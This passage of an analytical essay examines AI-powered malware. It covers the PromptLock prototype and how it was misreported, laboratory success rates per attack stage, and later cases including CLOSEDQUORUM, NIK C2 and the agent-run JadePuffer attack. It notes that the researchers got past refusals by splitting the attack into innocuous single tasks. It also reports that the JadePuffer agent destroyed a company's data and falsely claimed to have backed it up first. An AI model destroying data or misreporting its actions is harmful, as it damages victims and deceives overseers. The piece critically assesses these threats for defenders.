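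The February assessment was soon out of date. In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed the group had developed the exploit with AI. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026), a member of Google's team, described attackers moving from experimenting with AI to using it on an industrial scale. But the exploit, like PhantomRaven, is an example of attackers using a model to write code, which PromptFlux's critics had never disputed.

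## PromptLock's correction and the evidence of real attacks

The two views differ on whether these programs work and whether they reach victims. PromptLock is a good test because it worked in a laboratory but has no known victims.

### From discovery to correction

Someone in the United States uploaded PromptLock to VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. ESET (2025) found it there and announced it as "the first known AI-powered ransomware", listing seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows. The Hacker News published its article on 27 August. Neither ESET nor The Hacker News knew who had made it.

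PromptLock came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, where doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built a prototype to test whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned this two days after its announcement. ESET and The Hacker News added notices dated 3 September. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine, the NYU team itself had uploaded the program. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

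*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the prototype, states that the team released no usable ransomware samples. That is hard to reconcile with seven files on VirusTotal, unless the team considered the files unusable without a model server to contact.

### How it works, and where the model runs

PromptLock's code contains fixed prompts for the steps of an attack. PromptLock sends them through Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models and lets other software query them, to gpt-oss:20b, a model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The model returns scripts in the programming language Lua that run on Windows, Linux and macOS. Some scripts list the computer's files, and others copy selected files to the attacker or encrypt them. The model also writes a ransom note to suit the machine, which might be a personal computer, a company server or a controller for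 power distribution.

In the researchers' prototype, the model then reads a log of what each script did. If the script failed, the prototype includes the model's comments in a request for a better one. LameHug has no such check, and Hutchins criticized PromptFlux for lacking one. ESET thought PromptLock's function for destroying files was unfinished, but the paper reports tests of it, so the files on VirusTotal may have been an earlier version.

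ESET told The Hacker News that PromptLock doesn't download the model. With a proxy or tunnel to the attacker's server, the program would contact what looks like a local address while the model runs elsewhere. A reader could easily picture the model running on the victim's computer, because ESET wrote that PromptLock uses it "locally" and described a "locally accessible" model in its press release. Tom's Hardware, in the headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, also credited "local AI" with helping the program avoid detection.

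The NYU experiments similarly ran the model on a separate server, which had two powerful graphics processors. The victim machines had 4 or 8 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller model's file takes up about 14 gigabytes. So PromptLock still needs a network connection, which defenders can look for or block.

### What the laboratory tests found

Raz and colleagues used a Windows computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, ten of them sensitive, such as tax returns or lists of passwords. The team planned ten runs for each machine and tested both gpt-oss:20b and the larger gpt-oss:120b. The table gives the share of runs in which each task succeeded, with a range where the three machines differed.

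| Task | gpt-oss:20b | gpt-oss:120b |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the computer | 90–100% | 100% |
| List its files | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out sensitive files | 70% | 90–100% |
| Read those files | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Choose a type of attack | 100% | 100% |
| Copy files out (personal computer) | 50% | 70% |
| Encrypt files (company server) | 80% | 90% |
| Destroy files (controller) | 90% | 100% |
| Write a ransom note | 100% | 100% |

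The success rates for picking out sensitive files look too high. The paper defines success as finding all ten, but it also reports that the smaller model found 63% of the sensitive files on average and the larger model 69%, so the success rates probably reflect a looser standard. On the controller, where the important files were things like configuration settings, the models found only 38% and 48%.

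The smaller model's encryption script worked in 80% of runs, but it implemented the cipher correctly in only one of those eight. An attacker could adjust the decryption tool to allow for most of the mistakes, though according to the paper, the encryption might in rare cases be weak or the files impossible to recover. The larger model always implemented the cipher correctly, but the PromptLock files that ESET found used the smaller one.

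The larger model did badly at reading files because it refused between 68% and 86% of requests to extract private information, while the smaller model refused none. The refusals made the ransom notes less personal but didn't stop the attack, since the program could encrypt a file without reading it. The researchers gave the model one ordinary-looking task at a time, so it never received the whole plan. They didn't use a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

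A full run took about 23,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The team estimated that this would cost $0.70 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5, and almost nothing with a small open-weight model. But the team didn't test GPT-5, and wrote in the paper that cloud providers block such requests and may suspend the account. The estimate also leaves out the cost of getting into the victim's computer.

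### What a laboratory can't show about criminals

The experiments show that by August 2025, a freely available model could write working scripts for every stage of a ransomware attack on a machine that the attacker had already infected. Newer models would presumably do better. The scripts also differed every time, even with the same prompt and machine, which supports ESET's point about varying traces.

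The experiments don't show whether criminals would want such a program. They left out breaking in, spreading through a network, gaining administrator rights, evading security software and collecting the ransom. Criminals can already lease ransomware from gangs that have worked on these problems for years, and it would be odd to give that up for a program that sometimes botches the encryption. Raz and colleagues argue that automation would make small victims worth attacking because it removes the need for skilled staff. They may be right, but the experiments didn't test this forecast of how criminals would behave.

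The paper's claim of stealth also needs qualifying. In one closely monitored run, the program showed none of the bursts of disk activity that often reveal ransomware. But it encrypted only nine files, so there was little activity to detect, and the monitoring seems to have missed even the writing of those nine. An attacker trying to shut down a company would probably have to encrypt many more.

### How well the reporting held up

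The body of The Hacker News article was fairly careful. It said PromptLock was thought to be a proof of concept by an unknown maker, and quoted ESET's remark that the approach could complicate detection "if properly implemented". ESET's press release from the same day also called PromptLock a proof of concept, so the site probably didn't add that description later.

The update at the bottom of the page added the program's origin, a quotation from the paper and a comment from Raz. It left the rest of the text unchanged, so the article still states that nobody knows who is behind the malware, then names them several paragraphs later.

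The update also kept the sentence that calls PromptLock "another sign" that AI has made things easier for cybercriminals, "even those who lack technical expertise". That sentence no longer holds as written, because a university engineering team made PromptLock, so it is not evidence of what unskilled criminals can do.

The general claim has better support elsewhere, including in the article's next paragraph. There the site reports that Anthropic had banned two users of its Claude models, one for stealing data from at least 17 organizations and extorting them, the other for developing several variants of ransomware. These were real criminals, but they used a model as an assistant, and the article doesn't say their malware queried one. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompts that attackers had left on computers. Talos found that novices were using AI to put together buggy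 malware, while sophisticated attackers got more out of it. So AI probably does make cybercrime easier, but it doesn't give novices the skills of experts.

ESET conceded less than The Hacker News did. In its notice of 3 September, ESET says the findings "remain valid" and the files are still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. If laboratory programs count, though, MalTerminal, which could also produce ransomware, probably came first. Google still included PromptLock in its list of AI-powered malware in November, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

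In the comment that The Hacker News added, Raz acknowledges that the alarm rested on an "erroneous belief". He takes the mistake as evidence for the team's argument, saying it shows such systems are "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts".

This seems too generous to the prototype. ESET was right that the program could encrypt files and that it was probably a proof of concept. It didn't know who had written the program, and code often doesn't reveal that, however simple or sophisticated it is. But the sample ransom note in the paper gives the address associated with Bitcoin's first block for payment, and Unit 42 lists that address among the signs of research code, because nobody can recover money sent there. If the files on VirusTotal contained the same address, it was a hint that the author didn't expect to be paid.

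### Counting samples in 2026

Raz's prototype appears typical of what researchers find in file collections. Unit 42 found 405 AI-linked samples, of which 12 reached customers' computers. The rest were mostly research code, files companies uploaded to test their own defenses, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 query a model while they run, and it describes none of the 12 as doing so. Seven of the 12 according to the report's text, or eight according to its list of files, are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that someone probably wrote with a model's help. Another is a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written and not how it runs, which may be true of these 12 but can't be true of PromptLock.

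Another, simpler explanation for the low count is that the device records end in June 2025, so any sample that appeared later would count as never having reached a customer, even if it did. Unit 42 doesn't give the samples' dates, so it is impossible to say how much this lowers the count.

Other evidence supports this, but only indirectly. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of AI-assisted malware to known attackers or targeted attacks. In a separate 2026 article, Unit 42 wrote that attacks using AI were still a very small share of the activity it tracks. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarizes a Unit 42 study of two programs that do contain model queries. One was a data stealer whose connection to GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work, which the researchers called "AI theater". The other used a model to assess whether the computer looked safe to infect before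 installing anything.

### CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2

CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, gives models more control than PromptLock does. It has up to four models vote on a limited set of actions, then carries out the one with the most votes. It is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the models choose the actions, the attacker doesn't need a server to send orders.

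The version of CLOSEDQUORUM in public circulation is unfinished, with placeholder text where the access keys should be and a dummy address for outgoing messages. Fetterman worked out the voting system by reading the code, and Talos neither saw the whole program run nor confirmed any use against a victim. Unlike PromptLock, CLOSEDQUORUM has a link to crime, because Talos connected its developer to posts on forums where criminals trade stolen payment card details. It was therefore probably not academic research.

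A month later, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) described a program that appears closer to real use. NIK C2 lets an attacker control a Windows computer, record what its owner types and lock the screen for ransom. It can also send requests to OpenAI from the infected computer, for instance to analyze stolen data. Talos found at least three versions and a live server, and concluded with moderate confidence that the program was more than a proof of concept. Talos describes NIK C2 as "in the wild" based on those files and that server, but reports no specific victim.

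The model also has a smaller role in NIK C2, where a person writes each prompt and reads the answer. Raghuprasad argues that analyzing data during the break-in removes a delay that used to give defenders time to react. The time saved may be small, because the attacker could just as well send the stolen data to a model from their own computer.

### JadePuffer, an attack run by an agent

In *JADEPUFFER*, an analysis for the cloud security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) reported what he considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. An agent is a system in which a model plans a task, acts, looks at the result and decides what to do next. PromptLock carries its prompts onto the victim's machine, but the agent in JadePuffer sent commands from outside, so analysts had no malware file from which to extract its instructions or access key.

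The agent broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that machine for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server. According to the commands Sysdig captured, it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying.

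Clark has good evidence that a model wrote the commands. They were full of comments explaining the agent's reasons, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds later. It also responded sensibly to text that someone had planted for an intruder to read.

That planted text, along with a reference to a "jail", suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy Sysdig had set up. Clark describes the database server as a real production system, but Sysdig seems to have followed the attack on it through commands captured at the Langflow machine. Sysdig didn't see the agent's instructions and doesn't know how the agent got the database password. The agent claimed to have backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

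*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports an objection by Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who points out that a person still directs the model. Walton thinks the person in this case was unskilled, since they kept no decryption key and gave no Bitcoin address for payment. In fact, the ransom note did contain an address, but it is one that Bitcoin's documentation uses as an example. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, although the address also belongs to a working wallet and Sysdig couldn't rule out that the attacker owned it.

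Walton's objection weakens the claim that the agent acted autonomously more than the claim that it did harm. Someone chose to launch the agent and may have chosen the target. But if Sysdig's account is right, an attacker with little skill destroyed a company's data, which is much closer to the fear behind the "another sign" sentence than anything PromptLock did.

Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported a second JadePuffer campaign that July, with ransomware built to destroy the files of AI models. In *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026), ZeroFox expected such agents to change the ransomware business within six to twelve months, but had not yet seen anyone selling them as a ready-made kit.

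The Hacker News also covered JadePuffer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), but it is unconfirmed whether Lakshmanan wrote the article. There is no known article by him on CLOSEDQUORUM or Unit 42's count.
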